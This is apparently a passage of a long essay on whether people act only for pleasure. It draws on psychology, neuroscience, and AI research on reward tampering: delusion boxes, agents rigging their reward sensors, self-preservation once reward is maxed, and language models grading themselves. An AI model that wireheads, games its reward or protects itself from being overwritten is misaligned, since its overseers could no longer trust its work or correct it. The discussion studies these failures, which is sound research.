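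For Anna's dinner, the most relevant rival explanation is that people help in order to share the other person's joy when things improve. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments that tested this explanation. In one, students could help a young woman, but only some of them would hear afterwards how she was doing. If they were helping in order to enjoy good news, empathy should have made little difference to the students who would hear nothing. The results of all three experiments went against the explanation. A hedonist can still say that the helpers enjoyed imagining her improvement, but that brings back the question of whether they helped in order to have a pleasant thought or because they found the thought pleasant.

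Robert Cialdini and his colleagues raised a different objection in 1997. They proposed that people who help feel a kind of oneness with the victim, so that they are in a sense helping themselves. They measured this by asking people to choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to say to what extent they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. The philosopher Joshua May argues that this explanation fails on conceptual grounds, whatever the experiments found. Choosing overlapping circles doesn't mean believing that you and Elaine are literally one person, which would be a delusion. Even if Cialdini were right, his explanation wouldn't help premise 1 much, because someone who thinks of Elaine as herself may want Elaine out of trouble, and that isn't a desire for a feeling.

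Psychologists have since worried that experiments with so few participants may not replicate. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) ran a preregistered online study with 680 people and found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. But hedonists accept this link and dispute only the motive behind it, so replicating the link alone doesn't count against them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another possibility that Batson's experiments don't exclude. Many people believe that God knows what they do even when no human does, and they may help to avoid divine punishment. Sealed envelopes and promises of anonymity wouldn't remove that motive. But it would explain the results for Elaine only if the students also thought God was more likely to punish them for abandoning someone who shared their tastes. That is possible, but it would be an odd belief, and we would need separate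 evidence that they held it.

### The argument from evolution

Sober and Wilson think experiments like these can't settle the matter, because a hedonist can always propose another feeling that helping might bring or prevent, such as fear of divine punishment. So they ask which kind of mind natural selection would probably have produced, and they concentrate on parents.

Children do better if their parents look after them reliably. As the previous section noted, a hedonist parent's care depends on a belief that may fail. Sober and Wilson compare this with a bacterium that has to avoid oxygen. It could detect oxygen directly or detect something that usually goes with oxygen, such as being near the water's surface. Other things being equal, detecting oxygen directly is more reliable. Likewise, they argue, a parent who directly wants her child to do well has an advantage over one who wants only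 pleasure.

Sober and Wilson add that evolution wouldn't have needed much new machinery to produce such a parent. Even a hedonist parent can want her child to do well, as a means to her own pleasure. A parent who wants this for its own sake wants the same thing, and they see no reason to think that her desire would take more energy. Their view allows that parents may also care about pleasure, and a parent with both motives still has one if the other fails.

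According to *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (Schulz, 2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich finds three of the four arguments unconvincing even on their own terms. He thinks the fourth seems plausible at first but overlooks findings in cognitive science that give egoists several possible replies. For example, evolution could have fixed a parent's belief that caring for her child will feel good so firmly that ordinary experience never shakes it. A hedonist parent with this belief might look after her child just as reliably as a parent who cares about the child for its own sake.

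Stich, Doris and Roedder (2010), in *Altruism*, conclude that neither side has made a convincing evolutionary argument. They are more hopeful about social psychology. The encyclopedia entry, which draws partly on their chapter, also concludes that Batson has made a strong case against many specific egoist explanations but hasn't proved that altruism exists. One reason it gives is that the students who helped Elaine may have been following a moral principle or a social norm, without ultimately desiring her welfare. Batson himself says there is no clear evidence on whether people ever act ultimately for the sake of a principle.

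That gap matters a great deal to someone trying to prove altruism, but it doesn't help a defender of premise 1. A student who took the shocks because she thought it was fair, and who valued fairness for its own sake, was no more acting for felt reward than a student who took them for Elaine's sake. To defend premise 1, someone needs to show that the students wanted some feeling that the experiments failed to control for.

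## Is felt pleasure what moves people to act?

Batson's team changed what people could expect to feel, then watched whether they still helped. Neuroscientists can intervene more directly by changing how much an animal enjoys a reward or how hard it will work for one. Experiments since the 1980s have shown that enjoyment and effort often don't rise and fall together, though they should if animals and people pursue things for the pleasure of having them.

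Much of this work comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues, who distinguish *wanting*, their term for the pull toward a reward, from *liking*, their term for the pleasure of having it. A sight or smell can trigger wanting in this sense, and people may feel it toward something they sincerely say they don't want.

### How researchers measure wanting and liking

Researchers measure wanting by what an animal does to get a reward, such as how hard it works or how much it eats. Olds's counts of lever presses measured wanting, though he didn't call it that.

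Liking is harder to measure in an animal that can't talk, so researchers look at its face. In the taste reactivity test, they put a solution in a rat's mouth and count its expressions. Sweet tastes make rats lick their lips, and bitter ones make them gape. Monkeys and human babies make similar faces. Because the solution goes straight into the mouth, the test works even on a rat that won't cross its cage for food.

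A rat could perhaps lick its lips without feeling anything. But people can rate how much they enjoy something, and researchers can use those ratings to check conclusions drawn from rats' facial expressions.

### Removing dopamine and adding it

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge thought so too, as Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. He expected rats to lick their lips less in response to sugar after a drug blocked their dopamine receptors, but they licked their lips as much as before.

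The researchers then used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum, two parts of the forebrain that matter for reward. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of it never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet their faces showed normal liking when sugar solution reached their mouths. Their expressions also still changed with the value of the taste. The rats could learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that didn't act on dopamine made them like another one more.

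Adding dopamine made rats work harder for food and eat more of it, but they didn't seem to like it any better. The BBC's *The science of addiction* describes an experiment in which Berridge fixed a metal stick to a cage so that it gave a small shock when touched. Rats normally learn to avoid such a stick after a touch or two. When Berridge activated a rat's dopamine system, the rat sniffed and nuzzled the stick, got a shock, and went back to it.

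Results in people are similar. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as healthy people do, even when they show little interest in getting them. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, doesn't make ordinary people rate their pleasure higher. After a dose of amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge is a poor predictor of how much people like the drug, but it tracks how much more of it they want.

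In *Pleasure systems in the brain*, Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) attribute wanting to a large, widely distributed brain system and liking, which dopamine doesn't produce, to a few small "hot spots" within the same circuits. Researchers found such spots earlier in parts of the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and the cortex. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) maps another near the base of the forebrain, where opioid drugs and two other kinds of chemical increase rats' liking for sugar. According to the 2015 review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, the evidence about which regions cause pleasure comes from rodents. Human scans show which regions are active during pleasure, but not whether they produce it.

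*Our evolved unique pleasure circuit makes humans different from apes* disputes the distinction, arguing that animal studies can't replace people's own reports of pleasure. It cites evidence that a brain system involved in addiction evolved differently in humans than in apes. This is a good reason to distrust conclusions based only on rats' facial expressions, but the L-DOPA and Parkinson's results come from people's own ratings.

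Rolls objects to separating wanting from liking on evolutionary grounds. He argues that if genes specify food as a goal, that alone can make an animal work for food and produce an emotion when the food arrives, so the genes don't need to specify the two separately. This may well explain why wanting and liking normally occur together. But even if they share a cause, they are separate effects, and a drug or an injury can remove one and leave the other.

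### Dopamine as a prediction error

Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine represent the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys while giving them squirts of juice. The neurons fired when the juice was a surprise. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came on shortly before the juice, the neurons fired in response to the light and hardly responded to the juice. If the light came on and no juice followed, they fired less than usual.

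A simple formula reproduces this pattern. At each moment, the *prediction error* is the reward that arrives, plus the reward the animal now predicts, minus the reward it predicted a moment earlier. Suppose a squirt of juice is worth 10, and a monkey has learned what the light means:

| Event | Reward that arrives | Reward now predicted | Reward predicted before | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
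| The light comes on | 0 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| The juice arrives | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

A positive error raises the prediction for next time and strengthens whatever the animal just did, while a negative error does the reverse. The error is therefore a reward signal in the sense defined at the start.

The error doesn't measure how good the juice tastes. It is zero when expected juice arrives, though the juice is presumably still sweet. Berridge thinks dopamine makes the light itself attractive, while others emphasise what the animal learns from the signal, but on either view a burst of dopamine isn't the same thing as pleasure.

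At least two kinds of event seem to occur in the brain's reward centres, and the pleasant one isn't the one that does most to drive behaviour. This is a problem for Morillo's theory that everyone wants a single pleasant event in those centres.

### Patients with a button

A few people have had electrodes in their brains and a button to switch them on. Their cases are famous because they could describe how the stimulation felt.

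Most worked with Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, who began implanting electrodes in 1950, largely in patients from the back wards of state mental hospitals. He was especially interested in what he called the septal region. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* explains that this region included the septal nuclei and part of the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. His current may therefore have reached circuits for wanting as well as any that produce pleasure. In 1964 he reported that stimulating this region had caused some sexual arousal in 54 patients, but never an orgasm.

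In *Physical Control of the Mind*, the brain researcher José Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a device that let him stimulate several sites in his brain and counted his presses over seventeen weeks. He pressed most for a site in the septal region, which he said made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached orgasm, and often felt impatient and anxious. The current greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him a reason to press whether or not he enjoyed it. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), based on two patients, concluded that people will stimulate some sites at high rates for reasons other than pleasure.

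The best-known patient is a 24-year-old man called B-19. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that he had temporal lobe epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. Heath wanted to use electrical stimulation to make him attracted to women. A second paper by Heath, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, reports that B-19 pressed a button to stimulate his septal region 1,200 times on one occasion, 1,500 on another and 900 on a third. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* puts the 1,500 presses in a single three-hour session, or about one every seven seconds. He protested each time the researchers took the button away.

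Heath's second paper says that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and Moan and Heath add euphoria and relaxation. Some recent accounts nevertheless present him as wanting the current without liking it. The BBC article says that he didn't seem to enjoy it at all, and suggests that he felt a compulsion to press without any pleasure. He might have sounded more enthusiastic if the pleasure had been intense, but a theory that depends on his having felt none conflicts with what the papers say he reported.

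There are good reasons to doubt those reports, though. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so he may have told his doctor what he thought the doctor wanted to hear. Heath wanted the treatment to work, and arranged for B-19 to have sex with a prostitute during stimulation to show that it had. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into his data. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, point out that a 1963 paper from Heath's group on another man's self-stimulation does not report that he consented or understood its purpose. The counts of presses are probably more reliable than the descriptions of feelings, because a patient's wish to please his doctor or a doctor's hopes for his treatment can easily bias a description.

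*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the most detailed case, that of a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. According to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she soon noticed that the current gave her erotic sensations. She usually left it running at 75% of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength, but never had an orgasm.

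At her worst she stimulated herself all day. She neglected her hygiene and her family, developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. She kept going despite episodes of a racing heart, and at times begged others to limit her access. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. She evidently felt some pleasure, but it seems far too little to explain how much she gave up.

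Other patients have reacted differently. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two patients who felt euphoria during stimulation of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. One of them laughed and said that he could do this all day. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that some patients who received septal stimulation for pain felt well and relaxed, but one researcher found that it caused flushing and nausea. So whether a wirehead is happy probably depends a good deal on where the electrode is, and some might press constantly even though they get very little pleasure from it.

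### Can people act without expecting pleasure?

Premise 1 is about the pleasure people expect, not the pleasure they get, so none of these patients refutes it. The man with narcolepsy may have kept pressing because he thought an orgasm was close. If so, he was wrong, but he was still acting for pleasure, just as a person who buys a disappointing cake bought it to enjoy it.

A clear counterexample would be someone who acts deliberately, expects no pleasure, and isn't trying to relieve discomfort. Drug users come closer to this than the patients do. In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too low to produce any pleasure or detectable effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons gave a placebo and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study,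 opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but wouldn't work for a real placebo.

These results show that a drug can strengthen behaviour without anyone feeling anything, so in people too the reward signal can occur without felt reward. But they don't refute premise 1. The cocaine users didn't know that they preferred one button, so their preference was hardly deliberate. Their deliberate act was to press buttons in a laboratory, perhaps in the hope of getting high.

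People with severe addictions are a harder case for hedonists. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to reminders of the drug, such as the sight of a syringe. The urge can return months after they stop using, even when they no longer expect to like the drug much. Acting on it can take planning, because they may have to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a price. It is therefore more than a reflex or an absent-minded habit.

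A hedonist can reply that addicts take drugs to stop feeling bad. Some researchers similarly think that distress, particularly from withdrawal, mainly drives addiction. If they are right, addiction fits premise 1 very well. Robinson and Berridge agree that many addicts take drugs for relief, but doubt that this is the main cause of addiction. They cite a study of cocaine users whose withdrawal was fairly mild and brief, with no lasting effect on mood over 28 days. Yet people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

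Even without withdrawal, an addict may take the drug to end an unpleasant craving. In *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft, Peter Carruthers replies that he thinks the addict first acquires the goal of taking the drug and feels bad because something is frustrating that goal. If so, a wish for relief can't explain why he has the goal, because without it there would be nothing to relieve. The argument resembles Butler's and has a similar weakness, since once the craving hurts, ending the pain may be all that the addict cares about. Relief may explain what he does if he would gladly take a pill that removed the craving, but it probably doesn't if he would refuse the pill and take the drug.

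Carruthers also gives an example from his own life. He plays solitaire as a break from writing and decides that the next game will be his last. When he loses, he starts another, although he is bored, doesn't expect to enjoy winning, and doesn't mind the thought of going back to work. A hedonist could reply that he has a slight hope of pleasure that he hasn't noticed. This is hard to rule out because the only evidence is his own account, but the hedonist's only reason for believing in the hope is that the theory requires it.

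### Two ways to form a goal

Carruthers explains cases like these by distinguishing two ways people acquire goals. Often they imagine their options and notice the positive or negative feeling, called *valence*, that they have about each. But sometimes a cue, such as the sight of a syringe, creates a goal directly because of what the person got in the past, without any pleasant thought of getting it again.

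His best evidence for the direct route comes from rats. A rat learns to pull a chain for food, and the experimenters then give it a drug that makes it sick, so that the food would disgust it. The rat still pulls hard at first, and stops only after it has tasted the food while sick. If it chose by imagining the food and reacting to the thought, it should have stopped before tasting it. The value it learned earlier seems to be enough to create the goal.

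People aren't quite like this. As Carruthers says, the mere thought of a dish that recently made us ill can put us off it. To show that people also have the direct route, he cites experiments on subliminal cues. In one, a square or a diamond signalled whether people should judge a word's meaning or its number of syllables. When the shape for the other task flashed up too briefly for them to notice, they were slower and made more mistakes, as if it had given them the other goal. This suggests that a goal can begin without a pleasant thought. But this goal only interfered briefly with a word task, and the same may not be true of a goal strong enough to make someone drive across town for cocaine.

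If the direct route exists in people, premise 1 is false of some deliberate actions, so the universal claim fails. Anna may still have chosen her dinner by imagining it and liking the thought. Pleasure would then be involved in her choice, but that leaves open whether pleasure is her goal.

Carruthers doesn't think felt pleasure is what moves people to act. He thinks someone who enjoys the thought of a dinner with friends is seeing the dinner as good. Similarly, she uses her eyes to choose ripe tomatoes, but she goes to the shop for tomatoes, not for visual experiences. This seems right for thoughts about friends but less obvious for a hot bath, where the pleasure could easily be the whole point. According to premise 1, though, every deliberate action is like taking the bath.

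### Schroeder on what a desire is

Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to desire something is to have a reward system directed at it. Their view builds on Schroeder's theory in *Three Faces of Desire*, which starts from three things that desires normally do: they move people to act, they lead to pleasure when people learn that they have got what they wanted, and they make what people want a reward, which means that getting it drives learning. Many philosophers define desire by the first of these and some by the second, but Schroeder defines it by the third.

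Roughly, Anna wants her friends to eat well for its own sake if perceiving or thinking that they are eating well helps produce a reward signal in her brain. If she believes that her neighbour's car is blue but nothing in her reward system responds to that, she has only a belief. What she wants depends on what her brain is representing, in this case her friends' meal. The reward signal isn't the object of her desire, though it is part of what makes her state a desire.

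Schroeder treats action and pleasure as effects that desire often has, rather than as desire itself. A person can want her friends' flight to have landed safely even though she can do nothing about it. She can also want something and feel no pleasure when she gets it.

On this theory, an electrode could set off the reward signal without the person representing anything as having gone well. The current would then reinforce the pressing without fulfilling any desire, except perhaps a desire for the sensations it produced. That may describe the thalamic patient, who kept turning the dial and begged for help stopping.

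However, the rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, so dopamine can't be the only signal that teaches animals what to value. Schroeder can reply that learning to avoid things uses a separate punishment signal, and that his theory requires a learning signal, but not dopamine in particular.

A hedonist can also accept the definition and claim that only pleasure sets off the reward signal for its own sake. The laughter at Anna's table would then count only because it predicted that she would feel good. Schroeder's definition doesn't exclude this, so whether it's true depends on how human brains work. Schultz's experiments on monkeys don't settle the question, because the light may have mattered to the monkeys only as a sign of something pleasant. But their neurons responded before any juice had reached their tongues, so the signal can come before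 the pleasure of drinking.

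## Does an agent that learns from reward come to seek reward?

On Schroeder's theory, reward shapes everything Anna wants. Defenders of the universal claim often go further and argue that if brains learn by reinforcement, people must seek reward.

Computer scientists can examine that inference because they can specify exactly how an artificial agent learns and chooses. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries an action, receives a number as its reward signal, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high numbers. Such a program can learn from reward without aiming at it, although textbooks usually describe it as maximising reward. It is also possible for an agent to aim at reward without having been trained by it.

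### Three agents that can cook

Suppose an agent can either cook a meal, which earns a reward of 1, or press a button, which earns a reward of 10 but produces no food.

The first agent learns by trial and error. It keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, starting at 0, and takes whichever action has the higher estimate. After acting, it moves that action's estimate halfway towards the reward it got, which is what a learning rate of 0.5 means:

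new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (reward − old estimate)

At the start the two estimates are tied, and the agent happens to cook.

| What the agent does | Reward | Estimate for cooking | Estimate for the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cooks again | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Presses the button by accident | 10 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Presses it on purpose | 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 |

This agent never cooks again after one accidental press, but without that press it would cook forever, even though ten times as much reward was available. It would keep cooking even if cooking stopped earning anything, because halving an estimate never brings it down to 0.

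Designers often make learners act at random now and then so that they discover better options. If this agent chose at random one time in twenty, it would have about an 8% chance of making a hundred choices without a press.

The other two agents plan. Each has a model of the world that includes the button, and uses it to predict what an action would lead to. The second is a *reward-maximising agent*, which picks the action with the most predicted reward. Write *P(s | a)* for the probability of ending up in state *s* after action *a*, and *P(r | s)* for the probability of receiving reward *r* in that state. Then, adding over all states and rewards:

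value of *a* = Σ *P(s | a)* × *P(r | s)* × *r*

The third agent has a *world-based goal*, which means a goal defined over states of the world as it models them and not over its own reward signal. Its goal is meals. If *u(s)* is the number of meals in state *s*, then, adding over all states:

value of *a* = Σ *P(s | a)* × *u(s)*

Everitt and Hutter define the two kinds of agent this way, in different notation. If the stew fails one time in five and a failed stew earns nothing, both planners value cooking at 0.8. The reward maximiser values pressing the button at 10, so it presses it at once, without ever having tried it. The meal planner values pressing the button at 0 and never does it, although it can accurately predict the reward of 10.

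For the first few days, the learner would look like the meal planner to an observer. After the accident, it would look like the reward maximiser. We could tell those two apart by telling all three agents that a second button gives a reward of 100. Only the reward maximiser would switch to it, because the learner's estimates change only when it acts and the meal planner's choices don't depend on reward.

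A defender of the universal claim could fairly say that this learner also aims at reward and is merely ignorant, since its estimates are estimates of reward. But many learning programs store no such estimates. They have only tendencies to act, which each reward strengthens or weakens, and it is harder to say that these programs aim at anything.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what ideal planners would do if they could tamper with their own senses. They imagined a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which the agent can program to change its observations. At first the box changes nothing.

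They compared four agents. The first tries to collect reward, which is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. The second tries to reach a goal as fast as possible, so it programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that would count as success. The third tries to predict its next observation, so it programs the box to show something predictable. Only the fourth, which tries to learn as much as it can about its environment, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it programmed itself.

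The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let *p* be its probability that there is a box, and *m* the average reward it would get by honest means if there is one. Using the box is worth at least *p*, since it gives a reward of 1 if the box is real. Not using it is worth at most *pm* + (1 − *p*), even if honest work earns the maximum reward when there is no box. Using the box is therefore better if *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *m*). For example, an agent that gets half the maximum reward from honest work will use the box if it is more than two-thirds sure that there is one.

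Surprisingly, the second agent also cheats, although it has a goal and no reward signal. It cheats because Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of its observations. If Anna's goal were to see four contented faces round a table, a good enough film would achieve it.

They also considered agents that can die, meaning that the environment can overwrite their code. In a simple version, the reward-seeking agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent that only wants to survive. Once it has fixed its reward at the maximum, it can lose reward only by ceasing to exist in its present form, so it protects itself. The rats that spent their limited feeding time on stimulation until they starved behaved more like the trial-and-error cook after its accident than like a far-sighted maximiser of reward, which would have kept itself alive.

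### Goals about the world

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to avoid the box, which he summarises in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). A *model-based utility function* scores the state of the world as the agent models it, rather than the agent's observations. The meal planner, for example, can foresee that the box would show it a splendid meal, but the state it predicts contains no meal, so the box scores 0.

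A standard example in online debates about wireheading is a paperclip-making machine that considers editing its own memory. It expects to make 1,000 clips if it works today. It could instead spend the day changing its estimate of the number of clips to a trillion. Like the program that picked option B earlier, it judges the edit by its present model and standard. It predicts that the edit would make no clips, so it values the edit at 0.

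A sceptic in that debate replied that the answer depends on how the machine is built. A cruder machine might simulate the edit, read the resulting estimate, and choose the edit because the number is so high. Evolution may have built people on the cruder plan, which takes fewer resources. People can tell a meal from the thought of a meal, but that doesn't show that they care about the difference, because someone can tell hundreds of typefaces apart without caring about any of them.

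Hibbard thinks that he, at least, is like the paperclip machine. He says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now. Butler's opponents would answer that Hibbard also expects addiction to be miserable, so his refusal fits hedonism too. Hibbard adds that this kind of agent needs an accurate model, but he doesn't see that as a special weakness, because a bad model causes simpler disasters too. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

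Not everyone thinks planners of this kind solve the problem for machines. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2013) reviewed the proposals then available and concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for rational, self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

An agent that cares about the state of the world can still wirehead, because its own sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent whose utility function is whatever its reward sensor reads. The only part of the world this agent cares about is that sensor, so it will rig it. They therefore require a utility function that ignores the sensor's state. The same problem applies to people if Morillo's theory is right that everyone ultimately wants an event in the brain's reward centres, which are also part of the world. Anna could then plan with a perfectly accurate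 model of the world and still press the button.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter also consider agents that must use reward to learn what is valuable. Humans may be more like these agents, since nobody is born with a list of what to care about. But such an agent can cheat in a subtler way, by arranging for evidence that its goals are easy to meet.

In their example, a chess program can either take an action with a neutral result or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to the theory that losing is bad (−1) and 1/3 to the theory that losing is good (+1). The neutral result is worth 0 under both theories. Suppose the program loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second theory predicts that reward after a loss, so the program will conclude that losing is good. If it judges actions by the beliefs it will hold afterwards, losing and rigging the sensor is worth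 1 and the neutral action 0, so it chooses to lose.

Their solution uses the fact that the program makes two predictions about reward. One is about what its sensor will show. The other is about what the reward would be if its theories of value were the only thing that determined it. With an honest sensor the two predictions agree. With a rigged sensor, the program is certain that it will see a 1, but its theories give a 1 only a 1/3 chance. Everitt and Hutter forbid any action that would make the two predictions differ. They prove that the expected value of each remaining action then depends only on the state of the world and on the program's present opinion about what is valuable:

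value of *a* = Σ *P(s | a)* × *C(u)* × *u(s)*

Here *C(u)* is the probability the program currently gives to the theory of value *u*, and the formula no longer includes reward. Losing is now worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral action. It can still learn from the rewards it receives.

The experiment used a toy world with 20 states, some of which distorted the reward. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state that displayed the highest possible reward. The constrained agent usually had only undistorted states to choose from. The proof covers only an agent that acts once, and the constraint doesn't stop anyone else from wireheading the agent.

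The idea suggests that Anna's pleasure when her friends ask for more stew may also serve as evidence that the evening is going well. She may rely on it as she relies on an oven thermometer. Producing the pleasure directly wouldn't make the evening go better, just as heating the thermometer with a match wouldn't cook the lamb. This fits Carruthers's view that to take pleasure in something is to see it as good. On this account, pleasure plays an important part in what Anna learns to value without being her goal.

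### Turner's argument

These planners have whatever goals their designers gave them. Training by reward may still tend to produce agents that aim at reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), though he says he believed it while writing his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

Turner gives the example of eating pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers a reward signal in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, perhaps "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". The signal doesn't add a thought about reward. If you had instead been thinking about how much the pizza would stimulate your reward circuitry, the signal would have strengthened that thought, and with enough repetition you could come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner thinks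 this is possible but sees no special reason to expect it to be the usual outcome.

Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever produced the robot's latest behaviour. Suppose the robot becomes clever enough to understand this and could seize the button. By then, training has given it habits and aims concerning rubbish. It can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and puts away less rubbish, so pressing is a mistake by its present aims. Turner thinks people mostly refuse to wirehead for the same reason, because they have come to care about things like dogs and can see that wireheading would make them stop caring.

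One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people don't aim to leave as many as possible. Training also selects just as strongly for wanting anything that reliably comes with reward. If robots earn reward only for binning rubbish, one that wants rubbish in bins earns as much as one that wants reward.

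That reply works best for an agent with a single task. If an agent is trained to solve mazes, write sonnets and bin rubbish, reward is the only thing that accompanies success at all three. Turner concedes that such broad training might strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts about any one task, but answers that it would equally strengthen doing the tasks. People's training is about as broad as any agent's could be, so the concession matters more for them than for his robot.

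Another objection is that the robot may press the button early, before it has any aims to protect, as the trial-and-error cook does. Turner accepts this and says trainers should keep the button away from a young agent for the same reason parents keep cocaine out of the crib. So his claim is about agents that acquire other aims first.

The most serious objection concerns agents that plan. In 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay is about methods that adjust an agent's tendencies directly and don't give it a model of the world to plan with. A program that searches possible futures for the one with the most predicted reward does aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question that a reader posted in response, cites Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Since people plan, a defender of the universal claim can say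 that Turner's argument doesn't apply to them.

### Weak and strong drives

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes, who studies how a machine built like a human brain might behave, divides a planning system into two parts. One is an agent that makes plans to satisfy its desires, and the other, which he calls a demon, edits those desires. When the agent's desire for an outcome doesn't match the reward that follows, the demon adjusts the desire to bring it closer to the reward. If the agent gives an outcome 10 points of desire and the outcome brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire.

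The learning process can't identify what caused a reward, so it adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent happens to be thinking about. The system as a whole can become better at getting reward even though the part that plans is aiming for candy and friendship, and may have no concept of reward.

Byrnes then distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, which is wanting more reward, other things being equal, from a *strong wireheading drive*, which is wanting more reward and caring about nothing else. He thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

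Byrnes gives two main reasons why the strong drive should be rare. First, if the demon gives most of the credit to thoughts that come slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward itself arrives too late to get much. He calls the second reason "Finders Keepers". Suppose a child finds that candy brings a reward of 4, and the demon raises her desire for candy until it predicts a 4. Years later she learns that candy activates certain neurons. Their activity would predict the same reward, but candy already predicts it. The error is 4 − 4 = 0, so the demon has nothing to correct, and she doesn't start to want the neurons to fire. Byrnes compares this to *blocking*, an effect in animal learning. A rat that already knows that a light means food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

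This explains how a planner whose desires all come from reward could still refuse the button. But it is a hypothesis about brains, and much of it depends on details Byrnes says he is unsure of, such as which kinds of thought get credit most easily. Finders Keepers also protects only against concepts that people acquire late. Children learn very early that some things feel good. If "feeling good" is among the first concepts to predict reward well, the same rule would preserve the desire for it.

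Another problem is that showing people lack the strong drive is easy but doesn't refute the degree claim. Someone who would give up her job and most of her friends for pleasure, but wouldn't harm her sister, has only a weak drive by this definition. The distinction is more useful against the universal claim, which requires everyone to have something like the strong drive. But a hedonist will deny that people care about other things for their own sake, and Byrnes mostly takes it as obvious that they do.

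He does offer one observation that is awkward for hedonists. He prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that changed, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. If he valued chocolate ice cream and loving his children only for the reward they bring, he shouldn't mind either change, provided that something else brought as much reward afterwards. A hedonist can answer that the thought of not loving his children is painful now. But as with Tom's life insurance, that leaves open whether he wants to avoid the pain or to go on loving his children.

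### Language models that grade themselves

Until recently there were few experiments on this question. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

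In the first of three conditions, an external score set the model's reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward, so it could get the maximum by writing nonsense and giving itself full marks.

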